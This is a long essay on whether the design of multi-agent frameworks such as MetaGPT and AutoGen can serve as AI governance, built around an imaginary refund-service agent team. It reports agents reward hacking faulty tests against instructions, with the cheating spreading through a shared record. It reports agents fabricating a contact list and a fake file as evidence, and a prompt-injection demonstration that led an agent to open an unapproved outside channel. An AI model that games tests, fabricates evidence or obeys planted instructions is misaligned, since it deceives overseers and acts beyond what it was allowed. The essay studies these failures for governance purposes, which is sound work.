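# Regulating LLM Multi-Agent Frameworks: Can Technical Design Serve as Governance?

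## What an agent team is and what governing one involves

A multi-agent framework is software for building systems in which several AI agents divide a job, pass messages to one another and deliver a finished product, very often computer code. MetaGPT and AutoGen are two well-known examples. Their designers chose roles, message formats, approval points and stopping rules mainly to make the agents work better. These choices also limit what the agents can do and leave a record of what they did, which is much of what lawmakers want from rules about AI. Whether the design can stand in for such rules depends first on what an agent team is and what governing one involves.

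### From one agent to a team

An agent here is a large language model (an AI system that produces text in response to text) inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, describes the loop in three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, and observes the result, then repeats the loop. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions such as editing a file, and feeds the outcome back as new text. It can also stop and wait for a person's approval. Tools are whatever the agent can reach through the harness, such as a search engine or a code repository. Saying that the model "plans" means only that its output looks like what a person would write when planning,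 and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

A fixed workflow can use the same model as an agent without being one. Suppose a shop's software sends each complaint to a model, asks for one of five labels and files the complaint accordingly. A programmer set the order of the steps in advance, and the model carries out one of them. An agent given the same complaint might look up the order, find that the parcel never left the warehouse, try the courier's tracking page and try something else when the page fails to load. This freedom makes agents useful, but it also means that nobody can predict the sequence of actions from the program. Reid and colleagues list several measures against the spread of errors, including first considering whether a workflow could do the task.

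Two agents become a system when one can affect what the other knows or does. The route between them is called a channel, and it can be a message, a shared file or a shared memory. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a working example, an experimental feature of the company's coding agent that is off by default. One session, the lead or orchestrator, divides the work and assigns it. The other sessions are separate copies of the agent, each with its own working context. They take tasks from a shared list and write to one another's mailboxes, which are files on the user's disk, so what each session does next depends on what the others have written.

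### A refund service, from request to release

The running example is an imaginary online shop that asks a team of five agents to build a refund service. The head of customer service types one paragraph saying that customers should be able to request a refund from their order page, and that the shop should pay small amounts immediately. The product manager agent turns the paragraph into a list of requirements. The architect agent uses the list to design the service, including what data it stores and how it calls the payment company. The design gives every payment attempt a new reference number so that each attempt can be identified in the logs. The project manager agent breaks the design into tasks and puts them in order. The engineer agent writes the code and adds a rule to retry a payment if no answer arrives within ten seconds, because payment companies are sometimes slow. The tester agent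 runs tests against a simulated payment company, which always answers immediately, and sends any failures back to the engineer agent. Once the tests pass, a staff engineer reviews and approves the change, and the release software puts the code on the live site.

These agents pass work to each other through structured handoffs, which are forms with fixed fields that software can check. If the product manager agent leaves the field for the largest automatic refund empty, the next step does not begin. If the requirements were free text and omitted that limit, the architect agent might well choose a figure itself.

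Three kinds of control apply to the team, and they differ in who can change them. A design constraint is a limit built into the framework or the deployment. For example, the engineer agent's credentials give it access to the code repository but not to the live payment account. A runtime check is a design constraint in which software outside the model tests an action as the agent attempts it, and can block or record it. The shop's own governance consists of rules it sets for itself, such as requiring a named member of staff to approve every change to payments. External regulation consists of duties that a legislature, regulator or court sets and enforces. A consumer law might require shops to refund buyers within a fixed number of days and let an authority fine those that pay late. Such duties can differ between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer,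 here the shop, which uses it under its own authority.

A developer can widen the engineer agent's credentials in a minute, and a manager with a deadline can waive the approval. They could also break the law, but they don't have the authority to waive it.

A control's name doesn't reliably show whether it limits what agents can do. In Anthropic's feature, a teammate working in planning mode sends the lead a "plan approval request" before it changes anything, but the software approves the request immediately, without the lead reviewing the plan. Ordinary permission prompts still apply to whatever the teammate then edits or runs, and users can write scripts that prevent a task from being marked complete.

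### Four practices that governance has to supply

Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder to carry out when agents work together. Any governance of the refund team must provide them, whether through software, office rules or statute.

Attribution establishes which agent caused an outcome and which person or organisation is accountable for that agent. This is mostly record keeping for a single agent, but in a team of five the evidence is spread across five contexts and the handoffs between them. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts on a mandate from someone entitled to give it. This becomes harder when one agent delegates a task to another, because the receiving agent should normally get only part of the delegating agent's authority. For example, if the engineer agent starts a helper to tidy the database, the helper should not have access to customers' card details.

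Oversight means that the people responsible can see what the agents are doing, understand it and step in. More agents produce more actions and messages, and the reasons for a decision may not be recorded in any single log. Evaluation checks whether the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose, both before release and for as long as the system runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop held with the Brookings Institution, has an overlapping list: standard agent IDs to support attribution, tests of agents as they interact, and clearer oversight and accountability. There seems to be fair agreement about what is needed, but much of the infrastructure does not exist yet.

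### Why governing each agent singly falls short

One evening the payment company takes eleven seconds to answer the refund service, and the engineer agent's rule triggers another attempt. The architect agent's design gives that attempt a new reference number, so the payment company's system processes it as a new refund and the customer gets the money twice. The tests missed this because the simulated payment company was never slow. Each choice had a sensible reason behind it, and a programmer could fix the fault in any of three places, so it is hard to single out one agent as being at fault. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, meaning that the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

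Errors also spread between agents, as in an episode Reid and colleagues recount from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. This is one anecdote about models that are now old, but it shows an error spreading through a shared file, without a message, in a group that already mixed models from different companies.

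Experiments give firmer evidence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that only code written to trick the test could pass it. The instructions forbade such tricks. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, so testing them one at a time would have suggested little risk. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

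A checking agent did not solve the problem either. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved just 1 cheat out of 172. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could still learn the method, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one.

Part of the apparent team effect came from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents not given it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the figures do not measure how often such a chain would start in ordinary use. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases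 where it could see an accepted cheat.

That last result is a reason to keep governing individual agents too. Many team failures begin with one agent's failure, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, and a more reliable agent passes on fewer errors. But a team of reliable agents can still fail. Tiberio Caetano, the Gradient Institute's chief scientist, said in a statement that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

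### What carries over from human organisations

Some of the methods companies have long used to get acceptable work from fallible people transfer directly to agent teams. Reid and colleagues list four: giving each role only the permissions it needs, separating duties so that no one both starts and approves a consequential action, keeping audit trails, and checking suppliers. In the refund team, for example, the engineer agent should not be able to approve its own code.

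Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes similar habits inside the company. Staff write down each agent's role, agents hold their own credentials, and one agent often checks another's work. Teams give an agent more autonomy one type of task at a time, after repeated successes, and some cap agents' daily work so that people can keep up with reviewing it. According to the article, none of these patterns are new for humans. The article is a vendor's account of its own practice and does not compare these teams with teams run differently.

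Separation of duties works among people partly because the person who checks is likely to make different mistakes from the person who acts. But Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A tester agent running on the same model as the engineer agent may therefore be a weaker check than their separate roles suggest.

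Other methods hardly transfer. An employee who cuts corners risks dismissal, and that threat partly substitutes for supervision. An agent has no career to lose, and its identity may last only as long as the task. Human organisations also escalate problems at a human pace, while a fault can spread through a chain of agents before anyone reads the alert. One flawed specification can produce hundreds of agents with the same flaw, which would not happen in a workforce of separate people. For such reasons, Kolt (2026), in a law review article on the economics and law of acting through others, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as they usually do on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and that operate at great speed and scale. Deterrence therefore has to act on people. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, much as a manager answers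 for a team.

### How organisations use agent teams in 2026

Teams like the one at the imaginary shop are still unusual outside software. For their August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They found that organisations had several agents but rarely connected them to work together. The agents interacted mostly through shared documents, calendars or code, when assistants working for different employees used the same ones. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding products already start worker agents that handle parts of a task in parallel under an orchestrator.

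Surveys give somewhat higher figures. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 53% of 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion reported deploying agents. The share orchestrating several agents across workflows rose from 9% to 18% in a quarter, a difference of about twenty organisations in a sample of that size. A global KPMG survey, as reported by the trade publication TechInformed, found 17% developing or implementing multi-agent systems and 9% orchestrating them across workflows. The surveys and the Australian interviews may also measure different things. A survey respondent could count a customer-service system as orchestration even if one agent only routes a query to another and the two barely interact.

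Use of agents in general is wider. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, which found that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up agents, against 22% at smaller ones. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling up coding agents. The survey does not separate single agents from teams, and some users might not know which they have, because when Anthropic's team feature is on, the lead agent can start teammates without asking the user to confirm.

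Organisations also supervise agents fairly closely. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 practitioners, in which 68% of agents in live use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. More recent figures on software releases also suggest caution. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among firms deploying autonomous agents, the share of respondents that allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A change that large in one month may partly reflect who responded. Even at the lower figure, more than half of these firms make some changes without anyone in the role of the staff engineer who approves the refund service,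 or may soon do so.

### The question about design and regulation

For those firms, the automated check is the governance, at least at the moment of release. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy and authority as things to design deliberately, and they were at the shop, where someone chose what the engineer agent's credentials would open. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* raises two questions that no technical setting can answer: whether an agent's actions legally bind the user who instructed it, and how liability for harm is divided among users, developers and intermediaries. A permissions file cannot determine, for example, whether the shop or its supplier bears the cost of the double refunds.

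Whether technical design can serve as governance therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the constraints built into an agent team hold well enough in practice, when agents err or copy one another, to provide attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. The second is whether anything obliges the provider and the deployer to keep those constraints, let outsiders inspect them and compensate the people harmed when they fail, even where dropping them would be cheaper. Design can replace external regulation only if the answer to both questions is yes without a law to enforce it.

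## Establishing who governs each agent and what it can affect

Checking whether the constraints on an agent team hold requires first deciding which agents belong to the system. The system's boundary follows the channels between agents. These may lead to agents that the organisation didn't buy and can't see, so an organisation chart is a poor guide. To draw the boundary, someone has to follow each channel to its end and ask who governs the agent there.

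### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort the possible answers into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets each agent's objectives and permissions, controls the networks and files through which the agents work, and can impose any control without asking anyone. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. The refund team writing its code is an example. An outside company may run the language model inside each agent, in which case Reid and colleagues treat that company and the shop as jointly deploying one agent. This keeps the counting simple, but the shop has less control than the tier's name suggests, because the outside company can update the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of what agent providers must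 do to comply, lists such updates among the things that change an agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to characterise.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The participants may negotiate the rules, or a marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. An agreement sets out what each participant must do, how they settle disputes and who is liable for what, while shared infrastructure enforces message formats and checks identities. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Federated governance can also exist inside a company, since any unit with its own authority, even a single team,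 counts as an organisation here.

Each participant can impose controls on its own agents, and whoever runs the framework can impose them on what passes between agents. A marketplace can suspend a seller's pricing agent, for example, but a rival seller cannot. A deployer can't inspect the design or logs of another organisation's agent, and it can't take back a commitment its own agent has made to that organisation without outside help. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000 in a marketplace, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The fault lies in the company's own systems, but the company needs the marketplace's dispute process to undo the purchase.

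In open environments, each organisation governs its own agents, but no common authority governs them all. Nobody can issue identities to every agent, so one that cheats can return under a new identity. A deployer can respond by giving its agent so few tools and such narrow instructions that a hostile counterparty can do little harm. It can also let the agent act more freely and rely on voluntary standards, such as public registries that vouch for an agent's identity. Reid and colleagues consider those registries largely immature because, although the cryptographic standards exist, no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. A deployer controls only its own agents, so wider measures require collective action. If a fault spreads through a public registry of tools, for example, no single deployer can order the others to stop using the registry.

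### How outside agents enter an internal system

Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation enters a tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, not because those agents become more capable. But other people's decisions can also change which tier it is in. The usual mistake is to classify a system as internal because its builders expected it to interact with a person. A customer may start using an AI browser or a personal agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, or a supplier may automate its side of a negotiation. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't govern, even though the company's own software hasn't changed.

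Reid and colleagues report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within limits Walmart sets, while the suppliers still negotiate through people. Once a supplier also uses an agent, two organisations' agents will be bargaining with each other, and tests that used human negotiators may no longer predict the outcome.

A company can't reliably tell when this happens. It can offer separate entrances for people and agents, but it can't force agents to use theirs, and capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles that websites use to screen out software. It is safer to assume that an agent may be using any public form, inbox or chat window.

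An agent can also extend the system by itself while it runs. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection to a Telegram bot they controlled. The agent then accepted and answered the bot's messages. The agent's owner had not approved this connection, and a diagram of the system made the day before would have omitted it.

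### Counting the links inside the team

The number of internal links depends on how the agents communicate. If each of the five agents in the refund team can message any other, each has four possible recipients, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 one-way links. For n agents the number is n × (n − 1), so if the engineer agent starts two helpers, the team of seven has 42. The planned handoffs, from requirements to design to tasks to code to tests and back to code, need only five of the original 20 links. The other 15 still count if the framework leaves them open, because an agent might use them.

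With a shared message pool, a common board where agents post and read messages, each agent needs only one two-way connection to the pool. The shop then has five connections to watch instead of 20 links, or seven instead of 42 with the helpers.

The pool reduces the number of connections to watch, but not how far an error can travel. A wrong refund limit posted by the product manager agent can still reach the other four agents, possibly all at once. The figure of five also assumes that the agents share nothing else. If the engineer and tester agents both use a code repository, that adds two connections, and a memory file shared by all five adds five more, for a total of twelve. Leaving out the memory file because nobody thinks of it as a message would repeat the error of the AI Village, where several agents came to believe that a contact list was real because of an empty file.

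### Building the inventory

An inventory lists what is inside the boundary so that someone can check it. It starts with the agents that are running, not the types of agent the company has bought. Two helper agents with the same instructions get separate entries because each has its own context and may act differently. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting identifier and linking it to a named person who is accountable for its setup and actions. If several agents share a service account, the logs may show what happened but not which agent did it or for whom.

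The next step is to record what each agent can read and change. Its credentials and tools are better evidence of this than its job description, which states only what its designers intended. The person compiling the record also checks whether other agents could have written anything the agent reads, including shared files, memory, tickets and databases. Agents can also influence each other indirectly, as when two shops' pricing agents react to each other's prices without ever exchanging a message.

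For the refund team, the result might look like this:

| Component | Who answers for it | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager agent | Head of customer service | The original request | Requirements form |
| Architect agent | Lead developer | Requirements form | Design form |
| Project manager agent | Lead developer | Design form | Task list |
| Engineer agent | Lead developer | Task list, code, test failures, log of failed refund requests | Code, including packages it downloads |
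| Tester agent | Head of testing | Code | List of test failures |
| Shared memory file | Lead developer | Notes from all five agents | What all five agents read next |
| Refund service (ordinary software) | Head of payments | Orders and refund requests | Customers' money, order records, log of failed requests |

A real inventory would give people's names instead of job titles. The last row is there because a component with no language model takes the most serious external action, paying out money. An inventory limited to agents would omit that component, even though the agents wrote its code.

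Each channel then gets a tier based on who governs the other end. The handoffs between the five agents fall under singular governance. The packages that the engineer agent downloads come from strangers, some of whom may be agents. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that among tools agents reach through a common connection standard, the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

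The inventory also needs a rule for keeping it current. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent can find and connect to new tools while running, an assessment covers only the tools the agent had when it was assessed. An inventory has the same weakness. One remedy from Reid and colleagues is to let agents connect only to services on an approved list, so that someone must change that list before an agent can use a new channel.

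### Why external actions come first

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's foundational task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. They rank this above classifying the agent's architecture, because EU law mostly applies based on what an agent affects. An agent that screens job applications and one that summarises meeting notes may use identical technology, but EU law classes the first as high-risk, while the second brings only transparency duties under the AI Act. They also give a scenario for each of eight other EU laws, and in every one the law applies because of what the agent does, such as processing a customer's address or suggesting a diagnosis.

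Their method is to ask four questions about each tool: whether it processes personal data, whether it interacts with a connected product such as a smart thermostat, whether it publishes or moderates content on a platform, and whether it operates in a regulated sector. The tool that pays refunds processes personal data, since a refund needs a name, an order and a payment record, so the EU's data protection law applies. Payment services law may also apply because the tool connects to a payment system. Since the shop sells clothes on its own website, the tool probably doesn't interact with a connected product or publish or moderate content on a platform. Whether the five agents legally count as one AI system or several is a separate question.

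Listing an agent's actions is also more practical than listing everything it might do with them. With k tools and n steps, an agent can follow up to kⁿ different sequences, so six tools and ten steps allow more than 60 million. Nannini and colleagues use this growth to show that testing every sequence before release is impossible, though examining six tools is still feasible.

The paper gives the inventory priority, but its compliance sequence, which runs from Step 0 to Step 11, doesn't include it until Step 9, after the provider has classified the system, assessed its risks and designed human oversight. Those earlier steps depend on knowing what the agent can do. For example, a provider can't decide which actions need human approval without a list of actions. It therefore makes sense to draft the inventory at the start and complete it at Step 9.

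A governor needs a list of external actions to establish which duties apply, the concern of Nannini and colleagues, and a list of internal channels to trace how failures spread, the concern of Reid and colleagues. For the refund team, the shop could use the entry "pays refunds" to identify which laws to read. It would need the record of internal channels to find that the architect agent's reference numbers and the engineer agent's retry rule could combine to pay a customer twice.

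### A customer's agent asks for a refund

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to get a refund for a jacket. The agent opens the order page and fills in the refund form. The refund service is ordinary software with fixed rules, so at this point the shopping agent is interacting with a program and does not affect the five agents that wrote it.

But the form has a free-text box for the reason, and the service copies failed requests into a log that the engineer agent reads every morning to look for faults. What the shopping agent typed can now influence the engineer agent, so the shopping agent is a sixth member of the system. If the team's agents message each other freely, the number of links rises only from 20 to 21, because the shopping agent can write to one agent and receives nothing back from the team. The original 20 links remain under singular governance, although they can now carry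 text from outside.

The tier of the new link depends on the customer. If the customer has logged in and accepted terms of use that cover agents, and the shop can rely on the customer to keep to them, the link falls under federated governance. The shop can limit requests per order, suspend accounts that break the rules and require agents to identify themselves. Payment networks may help identify agents. Reid and colleagues note that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

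If the customer checked out as a guest and the agent supplies only an order number, the link belongs to an open environment, even though the form and the software are the same. The shop doesn't know whose agent it is and has no account to suspend, so it can only change its own side. It could lower the limit on automatic refunds, keep the engineer agent from reading the raw log, or replace the free-text box with a menu of six reasons. With the menu, the link would still cross the shop's boundary, but it could carry only a code for the chosen reason, not an instruction.

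## Design choices in the first frameworks

A shop that replaces the free-text box on its refund form with a menu limits what an outside agent can send, and would do so for safety. The builders of the first multi-agent frameworks made similar choices, but they did so because their agents kept losing track of the job. In 2023, CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen tried out roles, message formats, turn limits and approval settings, several of which are still in use. These frameworks ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date, so their scores are better evidence of what the designers wanted to fix than of how agents perform today.

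### Roles set by an opening prompt

Chat models in 2023 needed a person to steer them message by message, and that person had to know the subject. Li, Hammoud and colleagues asked in *CAMEL* whether a second agent could do the steering. A person supplies an idea, such as a trading bot, and names two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. A separate agent rewrites the idea as a specific task. The trader agent then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer agent answers each with a solution. Both work from the whole conversation so far, and they stop when the trader agent declares the task done.

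In early trials, the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other, gave empty replies or exchanged messages without stopping. To prevent this, each agent receives a prompt before the conversation starts that states its role, the task, the message format and the conditions for stopping. The programmer agent's prompt includes the line "Never flip roles!" and an instruction to decline anything it can't do for physical, moral or legal reasons, and to explain why. Users can also add a critic, either a person or another agent, to choose between proposals.

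Both human judges and GPT-4 preferred the pair's solutions to those GPT-3.5 wrote in one attempt. This result favours conversation over a single answer, but it doesn't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of having more turns.

The message format is the part of the design that is useful for governance. The instructing agent labels its messages "Instruction:" and the other agent labels its own "Solution:". *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of data that language models generate, used these labels to detect role swaps automatically. The software counts a swap when the instructing agent's message carries only the "Solution:" label or the other agent's carries only "Instruction:". It counts a message with neither label, often an apology or empty praise, as an interruption. The check takes little compute because it doesn't need a model to judge the messages, but it ignores their content,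 so it would miss an instruction that the other agent labeled "Solution:". The researchers needed GPT-4 and human judges to find conversations that had wandered off the task.

Li and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce the need for people, and they did not present the roles as governance. They do discuss keeping agents in line with human intentions, and they simulated malicious uses. The stopping rule reflects their main aim, since one of the two agents decides when the work is finished.

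### Paired conversations in a chain

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) arranges such pairs in a chain to write whole programs. The chain has three phases (design, coding and testing) divided into five subtasks. In each subtask one agent instructs and another answers, in roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. A subtask ends after ten rounds, or sooner if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed result moves on to the next phase, because the full conversation would overload the models' limited context.

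The models often wrote code that was incomplete, wouldn't run or didn't match the request, and the researchers traced many of these faults to vague instructions. They therefore had the answering agent ask for missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before responding.

The test set held 1,200 short software descriptions. The quality score multiplied three measures: the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that ran, and the similarity between the text of the request and the code. ChatDev scored 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.40, against 0.15 for MetaGPT. ChatDev's score fell to 0.31 without the clarifying questions and to 0.22 without the roles. None of the three measures tests whether a program does its job correctly, so a refund service that pays customers twice could still score well.

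The round limit caps the cost of a conversation, but it can also end a disagreement without settling it. The results passed between phases are natural places for an inspector to look, an advantage Qian and colleagues mention, but the reasons behind them may remain in a conversation that later agents never receive. The clarifying questions could be more valuable. If the architect agent asks how large an automatic refund can be, the transcript shows that the requirements left this out. But the question goes to another agent rather than the head of customer service, and that agent may make up a figure.

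The agents also added features that nobody had requested, such as a graphical interface or harder game levels. Qian and colleagues count these as a benefit, but in a payment service they would be features that nobody had approved. They make no claim about governance, recommend the technology for prototypes, and leave safety to later evaluations.

### Required documents and a shared message pool

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) thought that conversation was part of the problem. They compared it to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes along a line of people, and worried about agents wasting turns on small talk. They proposed using standard operating procedures instead, which are a company's written rules for who does what, in what order, and what each person must hand over.

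MetaGPT has the same five roles as the refund team. Each role has a goal, constraints and tools. For example, the product manager agent can search the web and the engineer agent can run code. Each must produce documents in a set format. Agents post these documents to a shared message pool and subscribe to the types they need, so they don't have to ask one another or read everything. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived.

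Early versions relied on agents to find errors by reading the code, and the agents missed some. Hong and colleagues added a step in which the engineer agent writes tests, runs the code, and repairs it if a test fails, with at most three retries.

On two standard sets of short programming problems, MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% at the first attempt, and running the code accounted for 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points of those scores. On seven larger tasks, human graders scored how well the programs ran on a scale of 1 to 4. MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, and MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's. In a smaller test on two tasks, an engineer agent alone scored 1.0 and needed ten corrections. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager agents raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5.

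The ChatDev and MetaGPT papers each report beating the other's system, but neither comparison shows which design is better because the tasks, scoring and language models differed. ChatDev's tests used GPT-3.5, and MetaGPT's score on five tasks fell from 3.8 to 2.8 when its developers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

The required documents create points where software can pause the work, and the pool keeps the documents in one place. The subscriptions filter what an agent receives, but any agent can still retrieve other material from the pool, so a regulator can't rely on them for access control.

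Of the four papers, only MetaGPT uses the language of regulation. Its conclusion calls the work "an early attempt to regulate LLM-based multi-agent frameworks", where "regulate" seems to mean keeping the agents orderly. The paper doesn't develop this claim, and its experiments measure code quality and cost, not whether anyone could trace or prevent harm.

An appendix states that people can start, observe and stop a run, and that the engineers who use MetaGPT are responsible for the outcome. It also lists interrupting an individual agent as a key challenge for users. This may mean that people can stop a whole run but not a single agent, which would give them only coarse control. Another appendix describes an extension in which agents use feedback from earlier projects to rewrite their own constraint prompts before each new one. This could improve their work, but anyone who had approved the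 constraints for one project could not assume that they still applied to the next.

### The refund request in MetaGPT's sequence

Suppose the shop had used the original MetaGPT for its refund service. The head of customer service would type the paragraph, and the five agents would work through the procedure without further human input. The table lists the documents each agent would produce, based on the demonstration in Hong and colleagues' paper. It also lists the choices that no required field explains.

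| Agent | Records it leaves | Decisions without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Original request, goals, user stories, competitor analysis, prioritised requirements | Whether a person or the agent chose the refund limit |
| Architect | Technical approach, file list, data structures, interfaces, diagram of calls, note of anything unclear | Why each payment attempt gets a new reference number |
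| Project manager | Task list, with the purpose of each code file | Why no task covers a slow payment company |
| Engineer | Code, tests, test results, repairs | Why the code retries after ten seconds, and whether the agent considered the reference numbers |
| Tester | Further tests and their results | Why the simulated payment company always answers immediately |

After the double refund, an investigator could find all three causes in these records, one each in the design, the code and the tests. This is an advantage over a long chat. MetaGPT also writes the agents' text to logs, which may include some of their reasons, but nothing requires an agent to explain its decisions. The records would contain no approval because MetaGPT's sequence ends with finished software, and the shop itself added the staff engineer who signs off the release.

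A completed field can also mislead. In the printed demonstration, the user asks for a program to draw images, but the requirements document and the architect agent's design both describe a colour meter. The design's field for anything unclear reads "The requirement is clear to me." The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, and its authors may have mixed up two runs. Software that only checked whether the fields were filled in would have accepted both documents.

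### Reply limits and human-input settings

MetaGPT's fixed sequence suits one type of work, whereas Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoGen* so that developers could build many types of team without writing each from scratch. An AutoGen agent can draw on a language model, tools, a person or a mixture of these. It automatically replies to each message it receives unless a stopping condition applies. Developers can also use a group chat, in which a manager agent repeatedly picks the next speaker and sends that speaker's message to everyone.

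A developer controls the conversation through plain-language instructions or program code. An instruction might tell an agent to reply "TERMINATE" when the work is done, while code can cap the number of automatic replies. Wu and colleagues note that models don't follow every instruction perfectly. The cap doesn't depend on the model following instructions, because software counts the replies.

Another setting determines when the system asks a person for input. The paper advises developers to begin with "ALWAYS", even if they eventually want an autonomous system, and to consider "NEVER" once small-scale success has made them confident. People can also skip a request. In the paper's basic two-agent example, if the person enters nothing, the agent representing that person runs whatever code the other agent has proposed. A diagram of this team would show a human in the loop, even though code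 can run without anyone's approval. A governor therefore needs to know what happens when the person doesn't respond, and whether the log has different entries for approvals and skipped requests.

Wu and colleagues mostly tested performance. Two AutoGen agents solved 69.48% of a large set of mathematics problems, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. One experiment comes close to testing a safety control. A writer agent produced code, a safeguard agent checked it, and a third agent ran it only if it passed. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, this arrangement identified unsafe code better than a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5. The smaller gain with GPT-4 suggests that some of the benefit came from compensating for a weaker model.

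The AutoGen paper says that AutoGen supports human oversight, but it doesn't present the framework as governance. It says that clear accountability and ways to trace agents' decisions still need to be established, warns that large workflows may become difficult to log, and calls for safeguards against cascading failures. It also leaves developers to decide how much human involvement is appropriate.

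### Classical software processes as rules for agents

MetaGPT borrowed its procedure from human software companies. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) compares three procedures that such companies use. In Waterfall, each phase ends before the next begins, and work never returns to an earlier phase. The V-Model pairs each stage of development with a stage of testing, so that every requirement has a matching test. Agile repeats short cycles of design, coding and testing.

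The researchers built all three processes in MetaGPT and used them for 11 small projects, such as a Snake game and an expense tracker. They ran each project once with every combination of process and language model. They used two small OpenAI models and two from DeepSeek, which made 132 runs (11 × 3 × 4).

| Median result | Waterfall | V-Model | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 118 seconds | 226 seconds | 450 seconds |
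| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 |
| Bugs found by the agents' tests, as a share of test cases | 18.5% | 8.3% | 35.6% |
| Failures in human testing | 100% | 90% | 40% |

The V-Model links requirements to tests and makes both easy to trace, so someone looking for governance in these designs might prefer it. But a complete set of test reports can make a program look far better than it is. The agents' own tests found few bugs in the V-Model's programs, while most of the test cases that people ran failed. The agents and the people ran different tests, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the agents missed. A staff engineer at the shop who approved the refund service on the tester agent's report alone would risk missing bugs.

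Agile's advantage is less certain. The differences in human-detected failures had a p-value of 0.041, meaning differences at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the process had no effect. Ha and colleagues call Agile's superiority in quality "tentative rather than conclusive", although elsewhere they describe its code as consistently more reliable. Each combination was run only once, so luck could have affected individual results. The process had much clearer effects on code size and running time.

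### Which choices survived to 2026

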